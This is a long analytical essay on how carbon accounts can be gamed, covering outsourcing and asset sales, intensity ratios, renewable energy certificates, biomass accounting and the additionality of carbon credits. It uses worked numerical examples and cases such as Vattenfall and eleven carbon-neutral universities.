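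Neth's results apply in the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins, so moderate use of a proxy may be harmless or even beneficial. Neth also assumes that true value stays fixed while people optimise. This leaves out the most distinctive part of Nguyen's worry, that people's values change to fit the metric, after which there may be nobody left who cares about the difference between the metric and the original goal. Neth explains why value capture often has bad outcomes, but someone could reasonably think it is bad in itself, even when the outcome is fine.

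One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising as soon as true value begins to fall, though Neth concedes that the fall is often hard to notice. Noticing it is especially hard for a university or a company, which can't observe its own effect on warming. The best it can do is look at what its account leaves out, starting with any emissions that have moved outside the account.

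## Checking for emissions moved outside the count

A reported total can fall because an activity has become cleaner, or because somebody outside the reporting boundary now does it. Ian Thomson, a professor of accounting at the University of Birmingham, illustrates the difference in FM magazine's *Are you incentivising climate destruction?* with a supermarket that ranks its store managers each month by their stores' emissions. The top three receive medals and appear in the staff magazine. For six months every store improves. By the ninth month a few stores dominate the ranking, and the other managers complain that their figures have stopped changing, even though they have encouraged staff to cycle to work and customers to waste less food. Head office investigates and finds that the winning managers have cut their purchases from the supermarket's own farms and switched to overseas suppliers,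 while the managers at the bottom have done the reverse.

The ranking covers only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, so it includes the company's farms and vehicles but not anyone else's. Commuting and food waste fall under Scope 3, so the other managers' efforts didn't count towards it. Thomson drew on research to construct this scenario, but names no real supermarket and gives no tonnages. The scenario shows how such a measure could fail, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

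Suppose a batch of vegetables causes 2 tonnes of emissions if it comes from a company farm and 3 tonnes, including freight, if it comes from overseas.

| | Company farm | Overseas supplier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes inside the count | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Tonnes outside the count | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Tonnes reaching the atmosphere | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The manager is rewarded for a switch that adds a tonne to total emissions. If the overseas farm were efficient and caused only 1 tonne, the same switch would cut total emissions by 1 tonne, and the count would still fall by 2. The count therefore can't be used to tell a switch that lowers total emissions from one that raises them.

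Thomson cites research suggesting that the most common carbon measures capture only about 20% of a business's total emissions on average, and about 1% in some sectors, such as IT. National measures can also miss emissions. Cambridge Zero, the University of Cambridge's climate initiative, points out that Britain has cut its emissions at home while importing more carbon.

### Selling the polluting plant

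A manufacturer can move much more of its emissions outside the count by selling a factory. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) summarise their *Journal of Finance* study of 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They matched the sales to the Toxic Release Inventory, the US Environmental Protection Agency's record of each plant's toxic emissions over time.

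The researchers measured the environmental pressure on each firm with an index that combined coverage by environmental rating agencies, pension fund shareholdings, the politics of the area around its headquarters and any recent environmental incidents. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a firm became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9% to 31% more likely to close plants or make efforts to reduce their pollution. These are relative increases, so they don't show which response was most common.

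After a sale, pollution at the plant changed by the same amount as at plants that were not sold. That comparison has a weakness, because firms choose which plants to sell. They might keep the ones they can clean up and sell the ones they can't, while buyers might cut back at their other plants to make room for the ones they bought. The sales could then have reduced pollution overall, but Duchin and colleagues found no fall in the total from all of the sellers' and buyers' plants.

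Sellers' environmental ratings still rose by 160% on average, and their risk of enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency dropped by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 7%. Buyers paid discounted prices and faced less scrutiny, as they were more likely to be privately held and less likely to have an environmental rating. Many already supplied the seller or had a joint venture with it, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu calls this a "cosmetic" redrawing of the firm's boundary and stresses that it is legal.

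Duchin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with greenwashing, which seems about right. Sellers promoted their environmental improvements to investors after a sale, but a manager who treated the company's own pollution figure as the goal might do that sincerely. The study measures toxic releases rather than greenhouse gases, so it applies to carbon accounts only by analogy. The analogy is close where ratings depend on what a firm owns, but a plant's toxic releases and carbon dioxide emissions do not necessarily rise and fall together.

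Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, estimate that sales of polluting assets after the 2015 Paris Agreement moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to new owners, shifting the assets from Europe to the rest of the world. The sellers were mainly large European firms under pressure from investors, and they showed no sign of doing more to reduce emissions in other ways. An earlier version of the paper (2023) estimated that large emitters' emissions fell by around 11–15% relative to those of less prominent listed firms, and attributed most of the fall to sales.

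Owners under pressure sometimes scale down polluting assets instead of selling them. Darmouni and Zhang (2024), in *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation*, traced the ownership of coal power plants in the European Union from 2015 to 2022. Private investors' share doubled, while that of shareholders in listed companies fell by 9 percentage points. Using emissions data for each plant, Darmouni and Zhang separated plants that changed hands from plants that ran less or closed, and found that the listed companies had mostly scaled their plants down rather than selling them. The sellers were state owners, above all foreign states, whose share fell from 15% to 5%. Darmouni and Zhang suggest that listed companies may have behaved differently with coal because so many people were watching it.

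They explain the difference with a model of what owners care about. An owner who cares only about emissions from the plants it holds has a strong reason to sell them, while one who cares about total emissions has a reason to close them. In their model, total emissions would be 3 percentage points higher if shareholders of listed companies cared only about the plants they hold. A manager whose bonus depends on the company's own inventory has a strong reason to take that narrower view, regardless of personal opinion.

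### Oil fields after a sale

A change of owner can also raise emissions. *Transferred Emissions*, a report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, follows three oil and gas sales, including the January 2021 sale of Nigeria's Umuechem field by Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a company backed by private equity. Satellite data showed almost no routine flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, from 2013 until the sale. Afterwards the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet a week. Burning that much ordinary natural gas releases roughly 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as a mid-sized university might emit. Quartz reported a nearly ninefold increase, but because flaring had been close to zero, that multiple doesn't show how large the increase was. The buyer also planned to triple the block's oil production, so some of the extra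 gas may have come from producing more oil.

The two sales in Texas were less dramatic. Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin to a smaller private company, Percussion, in March 2021. Flaring there was already heavy, at 11.7% against a basin average of 1.5%, and it did not change fundamentally in the six months after the sale, while the basin's average fell by 38%. Apache sold about 2,100 wells to Slant Operating, of which 859 were inactive. Inactive wells leak methane until plugged, and plugging these would take Slant more than 120 years at its average pace over the previous ten years.

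Malek and colleagues say their cases are not representative, because they chose them from deals that they had already classed as risky and that had good data. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises broader evidence from Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman, who studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not been sold. Wells sold to small firms were especially likely to remain unplugged. Overall, sold wells produced similar amounts to unsold ones, so the typical sale neither shut wells down nor sharply raised output.

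Outsiders often can't track an oil or gas field's emissions after the field is sold. Malek and colleagues counted 886 deals between 2017 and 2021 in which oil and gas assets went from listed to private companies, which usually disclose less, and 541 in the other direction. Sanzillo (2023) reports in *Oil supermajors are meeting climate goals by selling assets* that Columbia University researchers found disclosure rules in the European Union, Britain and the United States inadequate for tracking the emissions of assets that the largest oil companies sell.

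### Emissions per pound of sales

Many companies report their emissions divided by their revenue, so that a growing business doesn't look worse merely for growing. This ratio, a type of intensity measure, has a flaw that is easiest to see when it is written out:

emissions ÷ revenue = (emissions ÷ units sold) ÷ price

A company's emissions intensity, measured per pound of sales, falls when its prices rise, even if it makes the same goods in the same way. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes and sells a million units at £50 each. Its intensity is 2,000 tonnes per £1 million of sales. If it raises the price to £55 and changes nothing else, intensity falls 9% to 1,818. Even if its emissions also rose to 105,000 tonnes, intensity would be 1,909, and the company could still report progress. In a year of high inflation, most companies can expect some improvement without doing anything to cut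 emissions.

Outsourcing improves the ratio too, because emissions leave the count while revenue still includes the full price of the finished product. Thomson therefore advises accountants to ask whether sales drive the emissions and whether the figure includes all the emissions associated with those sales.

Dividing emissions by physical output, such as tonnes of steel or units of electricity, removes the effect of prices, but total emissions can still rise. Vrbová (2018), in *Czech EPH is Europe’s second-largest CO2 emitter*, reports that the energy group EPH cut its emissions per gigawatt-hour by 13% between 2016 and 2017, helped by a larger share of gas and biomass plants. By the company's own count, its total emissions rose by 12% over the same period.

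### Why draw the boundary narrowly?

Thomson recommends measuring the whole carbon footprint, from raw materials to disposal, reasoning that employees can game a narrow measure more easily. There are good reasons not to include the whole footprint in every target.

A store manager doesn't control whether an overseas farm replaces its irrigation pumps, so a bonus that depended on those pumps would largely reward luck. But the manager did choose the farm. Thomson recommends judging managers by the emissions they are responsible for, and in the supermarket that should include their choice of supplier.

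Data quality is a harder problem. Companies often estimate the emissions from purchased goods by multiplying what they spent by an industry average. If a company spends £1 million on packaging and the average is 0.5 tonnes per £1,000, the estimate is 500 tonnes. If it then switches to a cleaner supplier that costs 10% more, the estimate rises to 550 tonnes, although actual emissions have fallen. A manager whose target uses this method would do best by buying the cheapest packaging.

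Errors in Scope 3 can also hide real progress. Suppose a company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions are 20,000 tonnes and its Scope 3 estimate is 80,000, so the usual measure covers one-fifth of the total, matching Thomson's average. The Scope 3 estimate could be wrong by 20%, or 16,000 tonnes, either way. The company could then halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, saving 10,000 tonnes, and the combined total might still go up.

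Companies' Scope 3 totals also overlap, so adding them together counts some emissions more than once and doesn't give the emissions of an industry or a country. Scope 1 totals can be added together if all the companies draw their boundaries in the same way. An investor or regulator who needs to add companies' figures together therefore has reason to prefer the narrow count.

Even Thomson thinks a Scope 1 and 2 measure is much better than none, since it reflects energy-saving equipment and more efficient deliveries. It seems reasonable to set targets on the emissions an organisation can measure well, as long as somebody separately checks whether emissions have been moved outside the count.

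### How to check a reported fall

The most useful check is to restate the base year's emissions. After selling a plant, a company should also remove that plant's emissions from the base year, so that the base year and the current year cover the same operations. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies are expected to do this for significant sales and purchases.

The Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall shows how much difference this can make. In September 2016 Vattenfall (2016) completed the sale of its German lignite business, which mined and burned a particularly carbon-intensive type of coal, to EPH and a financial partner. The annual report that Vattenfall published for that year gives emissions both with and without the lignite, which makes three comparisons possible, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

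| Comparison | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lignite in 2015 only | 83.8 | 23.2 | −72% |
| Lignite in both years | 83.8 | 67.7 | −19% |
| Lignite in neither year | 23.4 | 23.2 | −1% |

Restating the base year turns a 72% cut into a 1% cut. The middle row is misleading too, because Vattenfall owned the lignite business for only nine months of 2016. Subtracting the other operations leaves 60.4 million tonnes from lignite in 2015 and 44.5 million in 2016. The 2016 figure is 74% of the 2015 figure, about what nine months of normal running would produce.

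Vattenfall published the restated figures but claimed in a later brochure that the sale had "reduced our annual CO2 emissions" from 84 million tonnes to 24 million. Comparisons of the company's targets also need to account for the sale. Vattenfall (2012) had aimed to emit no more than 65 million tonnes by 2020. In December 2015 its board adopted a limit of 21 million tonnes for the same year. The new limit was lower but required a smaller cut from 2015 levels, only 2.4 million tonnes from the operations Vattenfall kept, compared with nearly 19 million from the whole company under the old target.

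A reviewer should also compare physical output, to see whether a company that reports lower emissions made less, made the same amount more cleanly, or started buying in what it used to make. For a university that has moved its servers to a commercial data centre, the reviewer would compare the amount of computing it uses, wherever the machines are. For Vattenfall's old plants, the reviewer would compare the electricity they generated before and after the sale. National emissions are a rougher check. According to Sandbag's *NEW DATA*, Germany's lignite emissions fell by only 1% in 2017, the first full year under the new owner, so the plants can't have largely shut down.

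The reviewer should then ask who runs the asset now and look for its emissions in that owner's account. Vrbová reports that the research firm Carbon Market Data used the European emissions registry to estimate 2017 emissions from every plant in which EPH had a stake, and arrived at 88.5 million tonnes. EPH reported 16 million, too little to include even half of what the lignite plants had been emitting. Someone who read only the two companies' own totals would have thought that most of the lignite plants' emissions had disappeared.

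This doesn't prove that the sale increased emissions, because Vattenfall might have run the plants just as hard if it had kept them. The terms of a sale can show whether the seller tried to influence what happened next. Holland (2023) reports that the investor group Ceres and the Environmental Defense Fund want sellers of fossil fuel assets to require buyers to continue existing plans to cut emissions. When Vattenfall announced its deal, it said the buyer would take on the duty to restore the mined land and could not pay dividends for three years. It mentioned no limit on the plants' emissions and no date for closing them.

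## Checking electricity certificates and wood fuel: eleven carbon-neutral universities

The supermarket managers and Vattenfall lowered their totals by handing activities to somebody else. The accounting rules also let a university report much lower emissions while using the same electricity and heating the same buildings. *Carbon neutrality should not be the end goal* (Barron, Domeshek and colleagues, 2021) examined the 11 American colleges and universities that had declared themselves carbon neutral by December 2020. More than 800 had signed the presidents' pledge since 2006, so these 11 were early to declare neutrality and were not typical campuses.

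For each institution, the researchers compared emissions in a base year between 2007 and 2012 with emissions in the year it announced neutrality. They used the institutions' own reports, filled gaps by writing to staff, and adjusted the figures to make them comparable. They counted emissions from fuel burned on campus, purchased electricity, commuting and flights, but not from food, building materials or other purchases.

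Carbon credits, unbundled certificates and bioenergy (fuel made from wood or other plant matter) supplied 77% of the combined reductions. The share at individual institutions ranged from 53% to 107%. It can exceed 100% because a campus whose own emissions have grown must cover the growth as well as the original total. Credits were the largest source at nine of the 11, and one institution relied on them entirely, making essentially no net cut of its own.

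About half of the institutions made meaningful cuts in Scope 1 emissions, with a median cut of 28%, but gross Scope 1 emissions rose at three. Aaron Strong, one of the researchers, says in The Campus Energy and Sustainability Podcast's *Carbon Neutrality Should Not Be The End Goal* that 28% was the median for the whole group, which would be a slightly better result. The four largest cuts were all at institutions that had switched to bioenergy, whose emissions the rules count as zero. Barron says in the same interview that, in an update covering 14 institutions, only about 8% of the reductions in direct emissions came from cutting on-site combustion emissions.

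Electricity looked far better. The median fall in Scope 2 emissions was 31% before certificates and 100% after them.

### How a certificate brings electricity to zero

Nobody can trace electricity from a particular wind farm to a particular socket, so the market-based method credits clean power to whoever holds the certificates, each of which covers one megawatt-hour. When a university buys a certificate, the claim to clean power moves from one customer to another, but the power stations need not do anything differently.

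Suppose a grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours, 30 from wind and 70 from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The grid emits 28 tonnes in total, an average of 0.28 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A university on this grid uses 10 megawatt-hours.

| | University's count | Other customers' count | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys certificates | 2.8 | 25.2 | 28 |
| University buys 10, others count what is left | 0 | 28 | 28 |
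| University buys 10, others use the grid average | 0 | 25.2 | 28 |

In the middle row, the other customers count the unclaimed electricity (the residual mix), which now contains only 20 megawatt-hours of wind. Their total rises by as much as the university's falls. In the bottom row, they keep using the grid average, and 2.8 tonnes of emissions go uncounted. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to stop companies using the grid average in this way.

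A reviewer should therefore ask for the location-based figure, which excludes certificates. But this figure also falls whenever the local grid becomes cleaner. The reported carbon intensity of New York State's grid dropped by nearly half between 2007 and 2017, so a campus there could have reported a large cut without using less electricity. The megawatt-hours used, which anyone can read on the bills, show how much of the fall came from saving electricity.

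### Whether the purchase leads anyone to build

Buying an unbundled certificate changes the grid only if the money changes somebody's decision. Imagine a wind farm that needs $40 a megawatt-hour to stay open and earns $45 from selling its electricity. Selling a certificate for $2 only adds to the owner's profit. If the farm earned $39 from its electricity, the same $2 would keep it open. Barron and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that certificate purchases are, in some cases, unlikely to increase the amount of renewable electricity, but this doesn't establish that they never do.

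A university's money is more likely to lead to new renewable generation if it goes into a power purchase agreement with a new project. The buyer agrees, typically before construction, to take the electricity and its certificates on set terms for years, and the developer can use that promise to raise finance. The agreement can also add generation indirectly, because many American states require utilities to hold certificates for a share of their sales. A utility can't use certificates the university has bought, so it may have to get another project built.

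Even so, an agreement doesn't guarantee a cut in emissions. In a state with a binding cap on emissions, a new wind farm may just allow other plants to emit more. The size of any cut also depends on which power station runs less as a result, since displacing coal reduces emissions more than displacing gas. And if the developer would have found another buyer on the same terms, the university's agreement has made little difference.

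Nine of the 11 institutions bought certificates, and seven of those bought only unbundled ones. Certificates also account for the University at Buffalo's drop in electricity emissions. In each case, whether the purchase led to new generation depends on when the generators opened and whether the university had committed to buy before their owners decided to build.

### Certificates in corporate targets

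Companies rely on certificates too. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), by Anders Bjørn and colleagues, covered 115 companies whose targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved. Certificates accounted for most of the reductions in these companies' reported Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The researchers also estimated that 42% of the Scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting changed, as Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports. That estimate depends on the judgement that certificates rarely lead to new generation, so it is too high if many do.

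The rules could accept only generators near the buyer, only newer ones, or only electricity bought through a power purchase agreement. In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) adjusted the reported Scope 2 emissions of 206 companies to estimate the effect of such restrictions. Up to half of the companies would have fallen behind their targets, even though their electricity use and the power stations supplying them would have been the same.

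The initiative has since adopted some of these ideas. SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) explains that certificates must now come from generation that could plausibly serve the buyer, though existing long-term contracts are exempt from this location rule. The projects must also generally be no more than 15 years old. This age limit is a proxy for whether the purchase led anyone to build. A 14-year-old wind farm qualifies, although its owner decided to build it long before anyone bought this year's certificates. The limit is still better than accepting certificates from a dam that opened in the 1950s.

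Companies whose electricity use is growing fast must also set a target for emissions rather than for the share of clean power. Otherwise a company adding data centres could raise its share of clean power every year while its emissions grew.

### Matching electricity hour by hour

Most accounts match certificates to consumption over a whole year, so solar power generated in June can cover lighting on a December night. Hourly matching counts a certificate only against electricity used in the hour when the generator produced it:

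matched share = sum over all hours of the smaller of (electricity used, clean electricity bought) ÷ total electricity used

A laboratory might use 1 megawatt-hour of electricity every hour and buy certificates for 24 megawatt-hours of solar power each day, generated at 3 an hour over 8 hours of daylight. On an annual count, its electricity is 100% renewable. On an hourly count, the share is 8 ÷ 24, or 33%, because the laboratory can use only one of the 3 megawatt-hours generated in each sunny hour and has no solar power for the other 16 hours. To raise the hourly share, it would have to buy wind power at night, pay for storage or move work into the daytime.

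In October 2025 GHG Protocol proposed to require hourly matching from large organisations in the market-based method, along with proof that the electricity could plausibly reach them. Most organisations would have been exempt from the hourly rule. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 22% of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly requirement supported it, while 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies the figures were 12% and 82%, while academics and non-profit groups split almost evenly. Support was 81% among data and software providers, though only 21 of them answered. Companies would bear the cost and data providers could sell the service, so these figures are weak evidence of who is right.

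Supporters of hourly matching mostly argue that no one should claim to run on solar power at night. They add that an hourly rule would reward storage and clean plants that can run at any time, both of which grids will need as they phase out the last fossil fuels. Some cite grid models from Princeton University, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency, in which hourly matching affects how much clean power purchases change emissions.

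Among opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage organisations from buying clean power at all, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. Utilities and certificate registries in many countries can't yet supply hourly data. A few respondents expected buyers to give up long-term contracts and buy more unbundled certificates, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

Opponents and supporters also disagree about what the market-based figure is for. Many opponents regard it as a record of what an organisation bought, which needs no physical link to the electricity it used. If so, finer timing complicates the record without making it more accurate. Supporters want the figure to reflect the grid, and many also want it to steer investment.

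A smaller group of critics thinks the proposal demands too little, because it doesn't require the generation to be new. A company near old hydroelectric dams could match its electricity use in every hour of the year with certificates from those dams, without causing anyone to build new generation. For someone whose goal is less warming, this seems the most serious objection. Hourly matching might still help indirectly if scarce night-time certificates became expensive enough to attract investment, but that depends on how many buyers stay in the market.

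Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime argues in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that companies should instead get recognition for the emissions their purchases avoid, which would favour cheap projects on grids that still burn a lot of coal and gas. This is closer to the goal, but sellers can exaggerate avoided emissions as easily as they can exaggerate carbon credits. WattTime also has an interest in the result, since one of its partners, Ever.green, sells certificates from projects chosen to "make dirty grids cleaner" (Simmons, 2026, *Making RECs Matter Again*).

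GHG Protocol has not settled the question. In July 2026 its standards board called for more work on several market-based approaches, reflecting different views of how a company can affect the grid, and sent the matter back to its expert group. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, do not expect another public consultation before the second quarter of 2027. The delay may be making some companies wait to sign power purchase agreements. John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive quoted by Trellis, says fewer companies have signed them this year, partly because prices have risen and partly because staff want to know the rules first.

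The Science Based Targets initiative still judges progress by annual matching, but it requires large companies with significant electricity consumption to publish their hourly share. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) calls the lack of a mandatory phase-in a missed opportunity. The compromise has some merit, because outsiders can learn how the hourly figure works in practice before anybody's target depends on it. Publishing the figure may also embarrass some buyers. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that large British businesses may have to review tariffs sold under that label.

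### Why burning wood counts as zero

Five of the 11 institutions burned wood or other plant-based fuel on campus. The resulting carbon dioxide warms the planet as much as carbon dioxide from gas, but most carbon accounts record it as zero, on the assumption that new trees will absorb the same amount as they grow.

Counting emissions from burning wood as zero made sense in the national inventories where the rule began. A country that records the loss of carbon when loggers fell a tree would count the same carbon twice if it recorded it again at the power station. In a 2009 article in *Science*, Tim Searchinger and colleagues explained that the Kyoto Protocol and various climate laws adopted the rule but also left out changes in the carbon held by the land that supplied the fuel. The carbon therefore went uncounted, even if somebody had cleared a forest to get the fuel. The article proposed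 counting chimney emissions and giving credit only for extra plant growth, or for waste that would have released its carbon anyway.

A campus carbon account can reproduce the error on a small scale. It counts emissions from burning wood in the boiler as zero and leaves out the forest that supplied the wood, which usually belongs to someone else.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the carbon returns. Suppose that heating a building with wood releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide where gas would have released 1, and that the harvested land then absorbs 0.02 tonnes a year more than it would have done uncut. The wood takes 50 years to draw level with gas:

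(2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 = 50

It takes 100 years to reach the zero that the university reported on the first day, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air adds to warming in the meantime. Real estimates vary widely. Barron and colleagues cite one study in which wood pellets became better for the climate than coal within a few years in Britain, and another in which wood from forests in the north-eastern United States took 50 to 100 years to do so. Most campuses were replacing natural gas, which is cleaner than coal, so their wait would be longer. A scientific panel advising the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2012 that bioenergy can be carbon neutral in some circumstances but that nobody should assume so in advance.

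Defenders of bioenergy reply that following a single felled tree is misleading. In a managed forest, owners cut a few stands each year while the others grow, so the forest's total carbon can stay steady or rise. Thinnings and sawmill waste would soon have rotted or burned anyway. A market for wood also gives owners a reason to keep land as forest instead of selling it for farming or housing, and some economists project that demand for wood would slow such conversion.

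The two sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree, because they compare the forest with different things. A forest might absorb 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide this year if left alone. If its owners harvest wood containing 20,000 tonnes' worth, the forest still gains 10,000 tonnes, which counts as a removal compared with last year. Compared with leaving the trees standing, the harvest adds 20,000 tonnes to the air if all the wood is burned. This second comparison is the right one for judging the decision to burn wood, provided the owners would otherwise have left the trees standing. If they would have sold the land to a developer, the harvest might have saved the forest.

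GHG Protocol is now choosing between these comparisons for forest products in general. SourceMaterial's *‘It’s nonsense’* (2026) reports that a method backed by the timber company Weyerhaeuser and the furniture maker IKEA would have companies report the overall change in the forests that supply them. In a pilot study, one American paper company's use of wood came out as a removal of 45 million tonnes of carbon, more than Sweden emits in a year. Scientists in the working group pointed out that buying wood for an office party bonfire would improve a company's figures under this method. Annette Cowie, a New South Wales government scientist, defends counting removals on land that a company manages. Weyerhaeuser's Vaughan Andrews says critics misunderstand what an inventory is for, since an inventory can't support a claim that using a product is carbon negative.

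Andrews is right about inventories, but a company with a large negative number in its account will be tempted to make that claim. In 2026 Searchinger resigned from the World Resources Institute, which helps oversee GHG Protocol, in protest at its handling of the issue. GHG Protocol is taking proposals on forest carbon until February 2027.

Several of the universities chose thinnings or waste wood, limited how far the fuel travelled, or used forests certified as sustainable. Barron and colleagues think these precautions help but can't guarantee a neutral effect in the short term. If the universities had counted all chimney emissions and assumed no regrowth, most of those that switched to bioenergy would have reported an increase in Scope 1 emissions. The true figure probably lies between that increase and the large cut they announced. A reviewer can ask for the chimney emissions to be listed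 separately and ask what would have happened to the wood if the university had not bought it.

### What the universities gained, and what they did next

The pledge did bring benefits. Deadlines prompted institutions to replace heating equipment, save energy and put solar panels on campus, and sustainability directors told the researchers that climate had become a normal part of decisions across their institutions. An earlier analysis of some signatories found that they used 27% less energy per square foot than institutions that had not signed, but keen institutions are more likely to sign, so the pledge can't explain the whole difference.

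Barron and colleagues would keep neutrality as an optional milestone, paired with a firm date for ending fossil fuel use on campus. They compared the universities' methods with a 2016 federal plan for cutting American emissions by 80% by 2050. Energy efficiency, new clean electricity, and electric heating and transport supplied 71% of the plan's reductions, but the universities had used them much less. The comparison is rough because it compares a national plan for several decades with what a few campuses could do quickly.

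By the time the study appeared, at least three of the institutions had pursued power purchase agreements with bundled certificates. Bowdoin College in Maine had gone further, with a detailed plan to electrify its heating and buy all its electricity from renewable sources through such agreements. It was the only one of the 11 the researchers knew of that was moving quickly from neutrality to ending its use of fossil fuels. Cost is one likely reason more were not doing so. Hamilton College, where Strong teaches, found that electrifying all its heating at once would be too expensive even for a fairly wealthy institution, and decided to convert its buildings gradually.

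## Checking whether a carbon credit stands for a real tonne

Most of the 11 carbon-neutral universities relied on carbon credits more than on anything else. Each credit is based on an estimate of what would have happened without the project behind it, and most of the problems with credits come from that estimate.

### How a credit is made

Suppose a developer wants to sell credits for protecting a tropical forest. The developer picks a rulebook for that type of project from a registry such as Verra, the largest certifier of rainforest credits, and uses it to set a baseline, which is a forecast of emissions without the project. Once the project is running, the developer monitors the forest, mostly with satellite images. An outside auditor then verifies the figures against the rulebook, and the registry issues credits, one for each tonne by which emissions fell below the baseline. The credits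 may change hands several times before a buyer retires them to make a claim. The calculation is

credits = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

where leakage means emissions that the project has pushed elsewhere, for example because loggers moved to the next valley.

Suppose there is no leakage, a developer forecasts that 1,000 hectares would be cleared without the project, 400 hectares are cleared, and each cleared hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project earns 600 × 500 = 300,000 credits. If only 500 hectares would have been cleared without the project, it saved 100 hectares, or 50,000 tonnes. The forecast was twice as high as it should have been, but the project earned six times as many credits as it should have, because credits depend on the difference between the forecast and actual losses.

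Deductions for leakage are often small. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 forest projects that deducted an average of 2.6% for activities that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for market effects. A separate study of the forest sector put average leakage at 39.6%, but its estimates ranged from −10% to 100%, so the right deduction for any one project is very uncertain.

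The formula also works only if the credit money caused the reduction. If the forest's owner would have protected it anyway, the project lacks additionality and the correct number of credits is zero, however carefully the auditor measures the trees.

Carbon storage may not be permanent, because a forest can burn or be logged after the registry has issued credits for it. Registries hold back some credits from each project in a "buffer pool" as insurance. West and colleagues argue that the pools are too small and that the cover ends with the project, so buyers may be getting only temporary reductions. The Suruí project in the Brazilian Amazon shows that a good baseline doesn't prevent such losses. Its developers drew on the knowledge of the indigenous people who live there, and theirs was the only one of 12 baselines in the region whose trend matched an independent estimate. Illegal mining and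 cattle ranching still overwhelmed the project.

Almost everyone involved in the sale gains from a high baseline. The developer has more credits to sell, and the registry typically collects a fee on each one. The developer also hires the auditor, who risks losing work by being strict and who checks only whether the project followed the rules, not whether the rules are any good. In an ordinary market, the buyer would complain about getting less than they paid for. But a buyer who mainly wants to announce carbon neutrality can do so whether or not the credit stands for a real tonne, and a high baseline keeps the price down.

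### Where the 16% comes from

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to find out how many credits are real. The researchers searched nearly 65,000 studies for those that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the project. They based their figures on 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects, whose credits amounted to almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all those issued. They also kept 51 studies of similar work that nobody had sold credits for, to help explain the figures.

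For each project, the researchers calculated

share real = additionality × (baseline − project emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued

Additionality is a share from 0 to 1, measured against the independent baseline, not the developer's. In the forest example above, it would be 50,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 0.17. Projects that issued more credits count for more in the average.

The researchers conclude that less than 16% of the credits were real reductions. By their count, 812 million of the 972 million credits probably were not, which leaves slightly more than 16%. The results vary greatly by project type.

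| Project type | Share real | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant effect | Profitability of wind farms with and without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant effect | 106 projects and similar forests outside them |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | One randomised trial and a recalculation of 51 projects |
| Destroying the industrial gas SF6 | 16% | Waste gas at Russian plants before and after the incentive |
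| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 48 projects and similar unprotected forests |
| Destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 | 68% | Waste gas at a few plants with and without the incentive |

Wind power credits fail on additionality. Credited wind farms in China were at least as financially viable as those built without credits. As with certificates, the income from credits is usually too small and unpredictable to determine whether a wind farm is built.

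American forest owners could earn credits without changing how they managed their land. The rules often set the baseline at the region's average carbon per hectare for the same type of forest. An owner who had logged lightly for decades already had more carbon than that, and could truthfully report the difference and sell it as credits. Economists call this adverse selection, because the scheme attracts the owners who need to do least.

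The cookstove trial is the most rigorous evidence in the table, though also one of the smallest studies. Researchers in India randomly gave 96 of 187 households a stove meant to burn less wood. The households with new stoves did not use significantly less wood than the rest. About 40% of them kept using the old stove as well, and they may have cooked larger meals. For the other 51 projects, researchers replaced the developers' assumptions about how often people used the stoves and how much of the wood would grow back with values from the scientific literature.

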